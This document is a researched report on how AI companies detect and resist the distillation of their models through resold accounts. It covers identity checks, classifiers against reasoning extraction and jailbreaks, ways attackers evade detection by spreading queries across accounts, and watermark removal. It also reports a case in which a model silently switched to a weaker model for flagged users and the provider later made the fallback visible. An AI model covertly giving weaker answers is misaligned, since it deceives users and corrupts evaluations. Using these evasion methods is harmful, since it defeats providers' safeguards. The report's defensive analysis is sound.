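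The advisory lists which models several of the companies used and for what. For example, it links Moonshot's Kimi K3 to data from Claude Fable 5, although Moonshot had denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies cite groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. It also notes that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness but present no direct evidence of state direction.

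Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give.

They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. The answers themselves probably cost little. Ten billion output tokens would cost $500,000 at GPT-6 Astra's current price, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would cost about $32,000 under the assumptions above. The objection makes more sense if "true cost" includes what the American companies spent on the models that wrote the answers.

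China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless the next day. In a statement translated in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

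The ministry's argument addresses whether distillation is normal, which the agencies accept. Their complaint is about how the companies got access. They recommend that American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that go straight to their maximum.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers.
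3. Share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers, because a campaign may be visible only when they combine their records.

The next section covers detection and altered answers.

### How resellers hide their customers

Many of the accounts in these campaigns reportedly belonged to resellers. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations". A customer sends a request to the reseller's address, and the reseller's software forwards it through one of the reseller's accounts with the AI provider, then passes the answer back. The provider sees the reseller's computers and whatever name and payment card the reseller used to open that account. If the provider closes the account, the software switches to another.

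Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. The agencies add that some resellers automatically obscure information about the user, and that copiers switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

In May 2026, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab published research that found resellers of Claude access operating openly on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and on GitHub and Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. SecureWorld reports that the resellers charge a fraction of the official price.

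Shared subscriptions may partly explain the low prices. The agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. SecureWorld singles out StepFun, which allegedly spread its traffic across employees' accounts. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows $1,000 worth of use, but the typical subscriber uses $100 worth. A team that always uses the full allowance pays a fifth of the normal price. A lower rate limit won't help unless it also affects the heaviest honest subscribers.

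### Payment and phone checks

The simplest check is to require payment. OpenAI's lowest paid tier requires $5 of credit, which an attacker would have to buy anyway to pay for requests. A payment card also lets the provider look for links between accounts, and shared payment methods were one of the signs that linked DeepSeek's accounts. An attacker can avoid being linked this way by using a different card for each account or paying a reseller that already has cards.

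Attackers can also pay with stolen cards. If the cardholder disputes a payment, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit from the account. This limits further use, but the attacker keeps any answers already received.

A phone check sends a code to a number that the customer must control. This stops a program from opening thousands of accounts with only invented e-mail addresses. Someone who can rent numbers or pay other people to receive the codes can still open many accounts, and people who share an account need only one number.

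### Verifying organisations and people

Stricter checks require a company's registration documents or a person's official ID. Providers have mostly applied them to particular features and account types. OpenAI, for example, reportedly requires verification for reasoning summaries. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because attackers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

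Verification fails when someone uses a stolen document. It also shows only who opened the account, so it can't catch a person who later lends or sells the account. A verified company can resell its access the next day, and its employees can share theirs.

Even an imperfect check raises an attacker's costs. If an exchange costs c, an account costs a to set up, and the provider closes it after n exchanges, then

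cost per exchange = c + a / n

At 21 cents per exchange, with invented account costs, this gives:

| Cost of setting up an account | Closed after 670 exchanges | Closed after 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.21 | $0.23 |
| $50 | $0.28 | $1.21 |

Making accounts expensive raises the cost per exchange by about a third, and closing them quickly raises it by about a tenth, but doing both makes each exchange nearly six times as expensive. A provider therefore gains little from strict verification if it takes months to notice abuse, or from fast detection if attackers can replace an account for a dollar. Replacement seems to have been easy. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

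Identity checks also cost honest users some privacy, which a later section weighs.

### Regional bans

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The Hacker News (2026) attributes this to legal, regulatory and security risks. OpenAI limits its free API tier to users in countries it supports.

A provider can enforce a ban by network address, billing country or company ownership. A reseller outside the banned region gets around the first two, and ownership is hard to establish when the customer is a newly formed company or an individual. A ban may also make copying harder to spot. Developers in China who only want help with their code can't buy Claude directly, so some use the same resellers as the copiers, and their ordinary requests get mixed in with the copying. We don't know how large this effect is. Allowing direct sales would reduce it, but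 would also give the accused companies easier access.

### Limits on new accounts

New customers get lower limits, which restrict their use while the provider learns about them. Anthropic may place a new organisation in an Evaluation tier, with limits below those in the earlier table, and raises them as the organisation builds a usage history. Anthropic says this is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. OpenAI's tiers depend on total purchases, so a customer can reach the highest standard limits by buying $500 of credit.

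Low starting limits work best against an attacker who needs many requests soon after opening an account. They do less against one who can buy established accounts, or open accounts months ahead and use them lightly until the limits rise. They also do little if the attacker needs only a few hundred exchanges from each new account.

### Checking the customers of resellers and cloud platforms

A provider may not know who its customers' customers are. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, Amazon handles the billing, and customers move to higher limits by paying Amazon's invoices. Anthropic says the fraudulent networks sent traffic through cloud platforms as well as its own API. If one seller checks less carefully than the others, attackers can use that one.

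Know-your-customer rules, which already require banks to establish who a customer is before doing business, would address this. A provider's contracts can similarly require cloud platforms and authorised resellers to verify each business that buys access, keep records, and close an account when the provider reports abuse. The provider can also ask for a stable code for each end user, like the optional field in OpenAI's API, so that one customer's misconduct doesn't make all the others lose access.

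These duties bind only sellers that could lose a contract with the provider. They don't deter an unauthorised transfer station, which has already broken the provider's terms. An authorised reseller also has a reason to check customers loosely, because it earns money on every request. The provider can test a reseller's compliance by trying to buy access under a false company name.

### US law and proposals

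In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the government planned to share information about foreign campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate. It was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory likewise recommends actions to companies but does not legally require them.

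Prosecutors might use existing laws. Just Security considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, a possible fit because the accused used fraudulent credentials. Trade-secret law is less certain to apply, because a court might not treat answers that a company sells to the public as secrets. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. Such a law would settle the legal question, but US courts would have difficulty enforcing a judgment against people in China under either new or existing law.

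Just Security's own proposal relies on economic penalties, in three stages:

1. Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named.
2. Create a sanctions programme that could stop American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for AI training. It would also target the operators of proxy services.
3. If the copying continues, freeze the laboratories out of the American financial system.

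The case for this plan is that a copier loses almost nothing when its accounts are closed, but could lose far more than the copied answers are worth if it is cut off from chips or cloud services. But the precedent for the first stage is discouraging. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the agencies now accuse the same company, under the name Z.AI, of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Zhipu was not listed for distillation, so it could not have escaped the listing by stopping. Still, if the accusation is true, the listing did not prevent the company from getting access to the model.

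The second stage is more relevant to account controls because it reaches the resellers that make bans ineffective. It would also give American cloud companies a strong reason to find out who their customers are. The plan acknowledges that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that the penalties could disrupt businesses that use Chinese AI or cloud services.

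## Detecting attack traffic and responding to it

Bans and economic penalties depend on telling attackers apart from customers. A provider can identify some attackers from a single request because they ask for something customers have no reason to want. Others send requests that look harmless individually, so the provider can recognise them only from a long run of requests or from the records of many accounts.

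### Requests for hidden reasoning

An attacker who wants a model's hidden reasoning has to get the model to write it out, which often leaves signs in the request or the answer. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning or repeat it between tags.

OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, according to OKDIARIO. It also runs classifiers on incoming requests and on what the model writes, including any data the model passes to tools. Developers write many of these tools, so they can read whatever the model sends to the tools.

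Anthropic's distillation filter uses two classifiers in sequence. Anthropic had already built a similar system against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the jailbreak system's first stage uses little compute to check the model's internal activations in every exchange, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to compute use. If the first stage sends on one exchange in 100, the second can be far slower than a filter that examines every exchange. The distillation filter may differ in its details.

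The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, the distillation filter has a false positive rate below 0.1% and is "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". Teams inside and outside the company attacked the filter, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. In October 2026, the filter ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract distillers, but weaker models may not have it.

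These classifiers can't stop a rival who collects only ordinary answers, because a request for working code doesn't show whether the caller will train a model on the reply. They also have to let through legitimate requests that resemble extraction. For example, a student may ask a model to show its working because they want an explanation, which OpenAI says its models still give.

### Runs of similar inputs

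Most of the attacks on classifiers described earlier need hundreds or thousands of related inputs. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) used this to detect model extraction in *PRADA*, which works in three steps:

1. For each new input, the detector finds the most similar earlier input from the same caller that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between them.
2. Once it has about 100 distances, it tests whether they roughly follow a bell curve.
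3. It raises an alarm if they depart too far from that shape.

Inputs from honest users differ from each other in many unrelated ways, and in the tests the distances between them came close to a bell curve. An attacker who trains a substitute model by the method of Papernot and colleagues makes new images by changing old ones by a fixed amount, so many of the distances are almost the same. PRADA, which checks for this difference, detected every earlier extraction attack it was tested on and raised no false alarms. But the tests simulated honest users with standard image collections, and real users' inputs may be less regular. An attacker who sends ordinary photographs would also be harder to detect.

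In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020) designed a detector to catch attackers searching for adversarial examples. It stores each caller's recent images and measures how close a new image is, on average, to the 50 most similar ones. They set the alarm level so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it. They counted how many times each attack set off the alarm, since the attacker could lose an account each time. If an account lasts about 50 queries, an attack of 1,000 queries needs 20 accounts, which is a small obstacle when accounts are cheap.

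*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) compares each image with those from all callers, so attackers can't avoid detection by switching accounts. To do this quickly, it rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping segments and turns each segment into a short code. It keeps a small set of these codes as a fingerprint, and two images that share enough codes are probably versions of the same picture. In tests, Blacklight detected all eight attacks, often after a few queries, and rejecting the detected queries stopped the attacks from succeeding. Adaptive attackers later defeated several detectors of this kind.

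Similarity is a weaker sign with language models, because honest developers often send the same instructions thousands of times with a different document attached. A detector can instead ask whether a batch of requests, taken together, looks like normal traffic. Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem* describes a June 2026 paper by Liu, Guo and Dong that does this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The method turns each request into an embedding and compares average similarities:

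discrepancy² = similarity within the batch + similarity within honest traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

Suppose honest requests have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. For a new batch of honest requests, all three averages are 0.3, so the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. Extraction requests might average 0.8 with one another and 0.2 with honest requests, which gives 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.7. The provider sets the alarm level using only honest traffic, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

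According to Didit, which sells identity checks, the method detected 100% of batches that contained only attack traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.3% on honest queries. Didit cites this result while arguing that providers should also establish who is behind each account. The mathematics gives some support to that argument, because if attack requests make up only a tenth of a batch, the squared discrepancy falls by a factor of 100, from 0.7 to 0.007 in the example. A reseller can therefore hide copying very well by mixing it with ordinary customers' requests.

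### Links between accounts

Accounts that one organisation controls often have the same payment details, registration data or network addresses, or send differently worded versions of the same prompt. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the US agencies' September advisory, including:

- use around the clock without the normal breaks
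- an unusual ratio of subscription use to API use
- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts
- sudden changes in the details that identify a user

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A company that processes invoices overnight also uses the API around the clock, though constant use of one person's chat subscription is harder to explain. A university may have thousands of students behind one network address. Several signs in the same set of accounts are therefore much better evidence than any one of them.

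In its July case, OpenAI more than tripled the number of users it had linked to the campaign by searching for related patterns in the prompts. Moonshot's accounts at Anthropic were lightly used, like the accounts in that campaign. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic counted 5,380 fraudulent accounts behind the customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude. Those accounts averaged fewer than six requests each per day.

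Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI said in November that it had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for distillation, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer. When it confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts.

These totals show that both companies are banning accounts, but not how much copying the bans prevent. An attacker who replaces each banned account within the hour adds one to the total with every ban. The totals also don't show how many honest customers the companies banned by mistake.

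Request speed is better evidence, because an attacker who slows down to avoid detection collects less from each account. An account that sends one request a minute gets only 120 answers in two hours. If setting up an account costs $50, as in the earlier example, the slower pace triples the price of each answer.

### Why more than half the alarms can be false

False positives cause the same problem here as in membership inference, because attacks are a tiny share of all requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 100,000 are attacks. A classifier catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests:

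| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest requests | 99,900,000 | 99,900 | 99,800,100 |

Only 47% of the alarms are right. That figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that are attacks. In a quiet month with 10,000 attacks, the same classifier would raise 9,000 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only 8% would be right. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help much more than catching the last 10% of attacks. With 100,000 attacks, the lower rate would leave 9,990 false alarms, and 90% of all alarms would be right.

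One alarm is therefore a poor reason to ban anyone, but it may justify refusing one request or examining it more closely.

### Adding up the alarms on each account

A provider can get much better evidence by counting alarms per account. Suppose the 99.9 million honest requests come from 99,900 customers who send 1,000 each. Each customer sets off one false alarm on average. If the 100,000 attacks come from 100 accounts that also send 1,000 requests each, each attacking account sets off about 900 alarms. The provider can ban every account with at least ten alarms and catch all 100 attackers. If false alarms occur independently, the chance that a given honest customer reaches ten is about one in nine million.

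The attacker can avoid this by spreading the same 100,000 requests over more accounts. The provider then has to lower the number of alarms that triggers a ban:

| Attack accounts | Attacks per account | Alarms that trigger a ban | Attack accounts banned | Honest accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 4 | 3 | about 23,700 | about 8,000 |
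| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 90,000 | about 63,000 |

The July campaign also averaged about four extraction requests per user. At that rate, the provider must either miss the whole campaign or ban 8% of its honest customers.

Checking the share of an account's requests that are flagged, as well as the number, would help at first. An account with three flagged requests out of four almost certainly doesn't belong to an honest customer. But an attacker can lower that share by adding a few hundred ordinary requests to each account, and a reseller's real customers send such requests anyway.

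The count can also mislead when the attacker isn't hiding, because false alarms often come from the same people. A company that makes a mathematics tutor may send thousands of requests for detailed working. If all 99,900 false alarms came from 999 such customers, each would have 100 alarms, and the rule that looked safe would ban them all. A provider should check how false alarms are spread across its customers and review large accounts by hand before banning them.

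A provider can recover some of the lost evidence by linking accounts. Suppose 500 of the 25,000 lightly used accounts have the same registration details. Together they have sent 2,000 requests and set off about 1,800 alarms, while 2,000 honest requests would set off about two. The provider can then act against all 500, including those whose own records look clean. However, a mistaken link can get a whole office banned for something a stranger did.

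### What the provider can do with a suspect

The provider's response determines how much harm a false alarm does. It also determines what an attacker learns:

| Response | Effect on an attacker | What the attacker learns | Effect on a wrongly flagged customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and give a reason | Loses one answer | This request failed | Can rephrase or complain |
| Slow the account down | Needs more time or accounts | The account has a lower limit | Waits longer |
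| Ban the account | Has to replace it | The provider has noticed | Loses the service until an appeal succeeds |
| Answer openly with a weaker model | Gets poorer training data | This request failed | Gets a usable answer and knows why it may be worse |
| Alter the answer silently | May train on poorer data | Nothing, until a quality check | Gets a worse answer without knowing it |

A refusal is the mildest response, but it in effect gives the attacker a hard label from the provider's detector. The attacker can reword a request until the label changes, much as the label-only attacks on image classifiers do. Banning a whole network at once reveals less about which signal exposed it, but the attacker keeps collecting answers while the provider investigates.

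A provider can also charge for refusals. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has billed some requests that its filters block before the model answers. The charge applies where Anthropic's own measurements put the filters' error rate below 0.1%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that honest customers can be charged too. If a blocked request costs one cent, 16,000 attempts cost $160, so the charge would mainly deter people who send very long prompts or make a great many attempts. An honest customer would also lose very little money, but may still resent paying for a request that got no answer.

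Turning away attackers costs the provider revenue. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. The company also caps usage by persistent abusers. Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new methods.

### Claude Fable 5 and the silent downgrade

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class, Mythos, to go on general sale. In the 319-page system card, which describes the model's capabilities and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that it would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,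 2026) describes the effect as a switch to a less capable model. Someone using Fable 5 to build an AI system could therefore get weaker help and take it for the model's best.

The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing advanced AI, which many people make openly as part of their jobs. It wasn't meant to catch people extracting Fable 5's reasoning.

AI researchers objected within a day, and some complained that the restriction would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued on X that a company with the top model should agree not to use it for its own work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

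On 10 June, Anthropic apologized, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the safeguard visible. From that week, flagged requests would openly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. API users would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic also explained why it had chosen secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust before release, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower. Users who don't know it has acted have less reason to look for a way around it, so the provider doesn't need to block every similar request as a precaution. Anthropic said the narrower safeguard had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

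Anthropic kept the restriction. It cited its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its models to create competing AI systems, and said it didn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. It also said the safeguards don't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

Making the downgrade visible let wrongly flagged users notice the mistake and send the work elsewhere, though it did not make the classifier more accurate. Visibility also matters for research, because anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at machine-learning tasks while the downgrade was hidden could have unknowingly published a score for the weakened answers.

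### The agencies' advice to alter answers quietly

Three months later, the US agencies advised AI companies to do something similar to suspected distillers. They suggested that providers vary their answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes or make the style inconsistent. Providers can also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. SecureWorld explains that distillers who know about a downgrade can get around it.

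The press reports are less clear about how sure a provider should be before it responds. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the agencies want subtle changes for "high-confidence malicious distillation requests". Help Net Security describes altered answers as a response to confirmed distillation, but switching to a weaker model as a response to suspected operators. In the base-rate example, the level of certainty required determines whether the provider misleads mostly attackers or mostly customers. If it silently altered the answer to every flagged request, it would alter the answers to 99,900 honest requests and 90,000 dishonest ones.

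The argument for responding silently is strongest against an organised campaign. A reseller can quickly replace a banned account, but if the service keeps sending answers that are less useful for training a student model, the rival may spend money and weeks of training on poor data. The agencies' milder suggestions also keep the answers correct, so a customer who receives an altered answer by mistake may lose very little. But the Fable 5 safeguard could weaken an answer that someone needed for their work.

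A careful rival may soon detect secret countermeasures, though. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". Suppose the real model answers 85% of test questions correctly and the weaker one answers 75%. About 170 questions are enough to make that gap three times the standard error. A rival who sends millions of requests can easily include these, while an honest customer rarely has a reason to test. A silent switch to a weaker model may therefore deceive customers for longer than it deceives the best-organised distillers. Small changes in style or in the route to a correct answer are harder to detect, but a student that adapts can recover part of what it loses to them, as the tests of antidistillation showed.

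The agencies also say providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes. Telling them would answer part of the objection from the Fable 5 case, but only for researchers the provider knows about. SecureWorld notes that heavy users and people running benchmarks can look much like distillers, and that honest high-volume customers may now wonder whether a provider is downgrading their answers.

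Silently altering answers is easier to defend when the evidence covers a whole network of accounts and the answers stay correct. Doing so after a single alarm is hard to defend, because a wrongly flagged customer can't appeal a change they don't know about. The provider can reduce the deception by stating publicly that it may alter answers to suspected distillers. This reveals little to attackers, since the agencies have already published the advice.

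### Tracing a copy through watermarks

Some copying never appears in the provider's traffic. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign companies have also bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. In such cases the provider sees only honest customers, so it has to look for evidence in the rival's finished model.

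A watermark can supply some. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", which change at every step. The model then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

z = (g − T / 2) / (√T / 2)

where T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. Ordinary text is about half green, so z is usually close to zero. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and the chance of this happening without a watermark is less than one in 100 million.

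A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of the same preference. Suppose 51% of its tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens, z would be only 0.6, which could easily be chance. In 40,000 tokens, z would be 4, and a score that high would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. The provider therefore needs a lot of the student's text, and should count repeated phrases only once because they are not independent evidence.

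Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. With access to the student model's parameters, they could detect the watermark even when only 5% of the training text contained it, and the probability of getting such a result by chance was below one in 100,000. Many of the accused Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so this kind of test can be run on those models.

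A rival who expects a watermark can remove it from the model they train, known as the student. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) tested rewriting the training text before training and cancelling the watermark's effect while the student generates text. Cancelling and a targeted form of rewriting both removed the inherited watermark completely, and cancelling also preserved what the student had learned. A watermark is therefore more likely to expose a careless copier than a careful one, and its absence doesn't prove that no copying took place.

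A watermark, like the signs of Claude's style in Kimi K3, shows only that a model learned from the provider's text, not how the rival got that text. The provider could use a different watermark key for each group of customers to help link the copy to particular accounts, but each key would then mark less text and be harder to detect.

### Sharing warning signs between providers

The agencies recommend that providers compare network addresses, domains, reseller names, query volumes and timing patterns to find campaigns spread across several companies. If a payment card appears on 20 accounts at each of four companies, each company might consider that normal, but together they would see 80 accounts.

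OpenAI says it shares such indicators with other model providers. It gave its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels for sharing threat information. It also worked with outside services to disrupt accounts that sent requests through them.

SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for sharing on the scale the agencies want. The agencies don't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. Companies would have to agree on how much evidence justifies sharing an indicator, because a false alarm at one provider could otherwise lock an honest customer out of all of them. An indicator should therefore come with its supporting evidence and an expiry date, since an address a reseller used in July may belong to someone else by October. Each company should also check an indicator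 against its own records before banning anyone.

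## Choosing restrictions that leave the service useful

A restriction on outputs limits every customer all the time, while a false alarm harms only the customer it hits. The provider may never notice the harm a restriction does, because a developer who needs a missing feature can use another service. Before restricting an output, a provider should find out what honest users do with it.

### What customers do with scores

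Suppose a moderation team runs 10,000 posts through a classifier that is right 95% of the time, so 500 posts are mislabeled. The team has time to review 1,000 posts. If the classifier returns probabilities, the team can review the 1,000 lowest-confidence predictions, which might include 300 of the mistakes. With labels alone, the team has to choose posts at random and would find about 50. It would have to review about 6,000 posts to find 300. These figures are invented, but probabilities make review more efficient wherever most of a classifier's mistakes are among its low-confidence predictions.

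Scores also let customers check calibration, meaning whether the classifier is correct in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Ten broad probability bands are enough for this and for most review queues, so coarse rounding barely affects honest users. However, it also does little against most of the attacks in earlier sections.

A provider could instead withhold the score and let each customer choose the threshold for human review. This works only if customers can't change the threshold often. Someone who can change it at will can send the same photograph ten times, adjusting the threshold to halve the range of possible scores each time, and find the score to within about a thousandth of the full range.

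Developers use logprobs from language models in similar ways. OpenAI's guide suggests using them to measure confidence in a classification and to check whether a retrieved passage contains enough information to answer a question. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is usually enough for choosing a category. *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* describes a test in which a model chose among ten document types, and the top two had 99.7% of the probability. A short list is less useful when screening for a rare but serious category, because the difference between 0.5% and 0.01% matters, but a token with either probability may be missing from the list.

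The same developer wanted to use logit bias to correct a model that chose one category too often. Another participant suggested comparing embeddings instead of requesting the logprobs of chosen words, but the person who wanted the logprobs said the task needed token probabilities. Posts from a few forum users don't show how common these needs are, but a provider can count how many of its customers use each setting before removing it.

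### Noticing that the model has changed

A customer who has tested a model wants to know when the provider changes it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the signature in the model's logits, described earlier. The customer maps the space in which the logits lie, repeats the measurement later, and compares:

| Logits for the same prompt | Space they lie in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
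| Changed | Same | New hidden instructions, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The LoRA row is a conjecture, but the general idea was tested on versions of a small open model saved at different points in its training. An output from one version fitted that version's space but not the space of the version before or after it. The same test could expose a company that sells someone else's model as its own, unless the company has trained the model a little further.

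Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the space without biased logprobs would cost about $16,000, so few customers can still afford the check. Chauvin and colleagues used a cheaper check, sending the same short prompt repeatedly and looking for a shift in the logprobs. A shift can show that something changed but can't identify the change.

Customers who receive only text have to rerun a set of test questions to detect changes in the model. If its accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, they need about 3,200 questions for the drop to be three times the standard error. Withholding logprobs therefore makes small changes much harder to notice, including any the provider makes by mistake.

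### Debugging without the reasoning

When an AI agent fails after 40 steps, its reasoning may show that it misread a date at step 12. A summary may leave that step out. After Google replaced the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in 2025, VentureBeat reported that developers complained they could no longer diagnose faults.

Developers can still ask for some explanation. Anthropic advises them to request a short account of the answer, the evidence behind it or a summary of the model's actions. But asking for a running log of the model's reasoning can now trigger the anti-extraction filter. That request may be in a tool description the developer wrote months earlier, so the cause can be hard to find.

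Claude Haiku 5.5 returns no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic charges the same for the reasoning either way.

Anthropic's case for hiding a model's readable reasoning is strong because rivals value it so highly, and the reasoning isn't a perfect record of how the model reached its answer. But a provider that hides it should give developers another way to find faults. For example, it could mark the step where the model changed its plan, or let support staff inspect a trace when a customer reports a failure and consents.

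### Changing software to fit the checks

Checks on returned reasoning also affect people who never try to read it. Anthropic lists common habits that now cause an error or make the API drop reasoning:

- updating the time or the remaining budget in the developer's instructions with each request
- adding or removing tools partway through a session
- inserting a reminder and deleting it from the next request
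- shortening old messages while keeping recent ones, with their reasoning, word for word
- linking to a "latest screenshot" that changes between requests

Developers can do most of these things another way. For instance, they can add a new instruction at the end of the conversation instead of editing the first one. If a conversation gets too long, they can replace all of it with a single summary, which needs no special handling. Leaving earlier messages untouched also saves money, because the API can reuse work it has already done on them.

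The change still takes engineering time. As a quick fix, developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning, but it then also drops all the later reasoning in that conversation. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. Its own applications, such as Claude Code, handle the blocks automatically, so the work is left to companies that built their own software.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to a cheaper Claude model loses Fable's reasoning. This affects developers who use a strong model to plan a task and a cheaper one to carry it out.

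A provider's own error can also make a signature check fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records an incident on 23 January, well before the new checks, in which the API rejected valid reasoning blocks. Customers who moved conversations between Anthropic's API and the Amazon or Google clouds had to stop doing so. Anthropic fixed the fault for new requests the same day, but some conversations from an eight-hour period could still fail.

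### Charges for requests that get no answer

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for Claude API requests that its safeguards refused before the model wrote anything (Anthropic, 2026). On 24 September, it brought back charges for refused requests in three categories, which are biology, help with building competing AI models, and extraction of reasoning. It still doesn't charge for other requests refused before any output, such as cybersecurity requests.

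Honest work can fall into the categories where customers are charged for refused requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that beneficial life-science and harmless machine-learning work can both trigger refusals. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a wrongly refused request with 50,000 input tokens costs 40 cents. If the filters refuse one honest request in 1,000, the charges add only about 0.1% to what a customer spends on input for answered requests.

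When a filter wrongly blocks a request, the missing answer can harm the customer much more than the charge for the request. If an agent makes 200 requests to finish one task, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives an 18% chance that at least one is wrongly blocked, assuming errors are independent. Anthropic reports a lower rate for its distillation filter, but false positives tend to cluster, so a few customers with unusual work may see far more of them.

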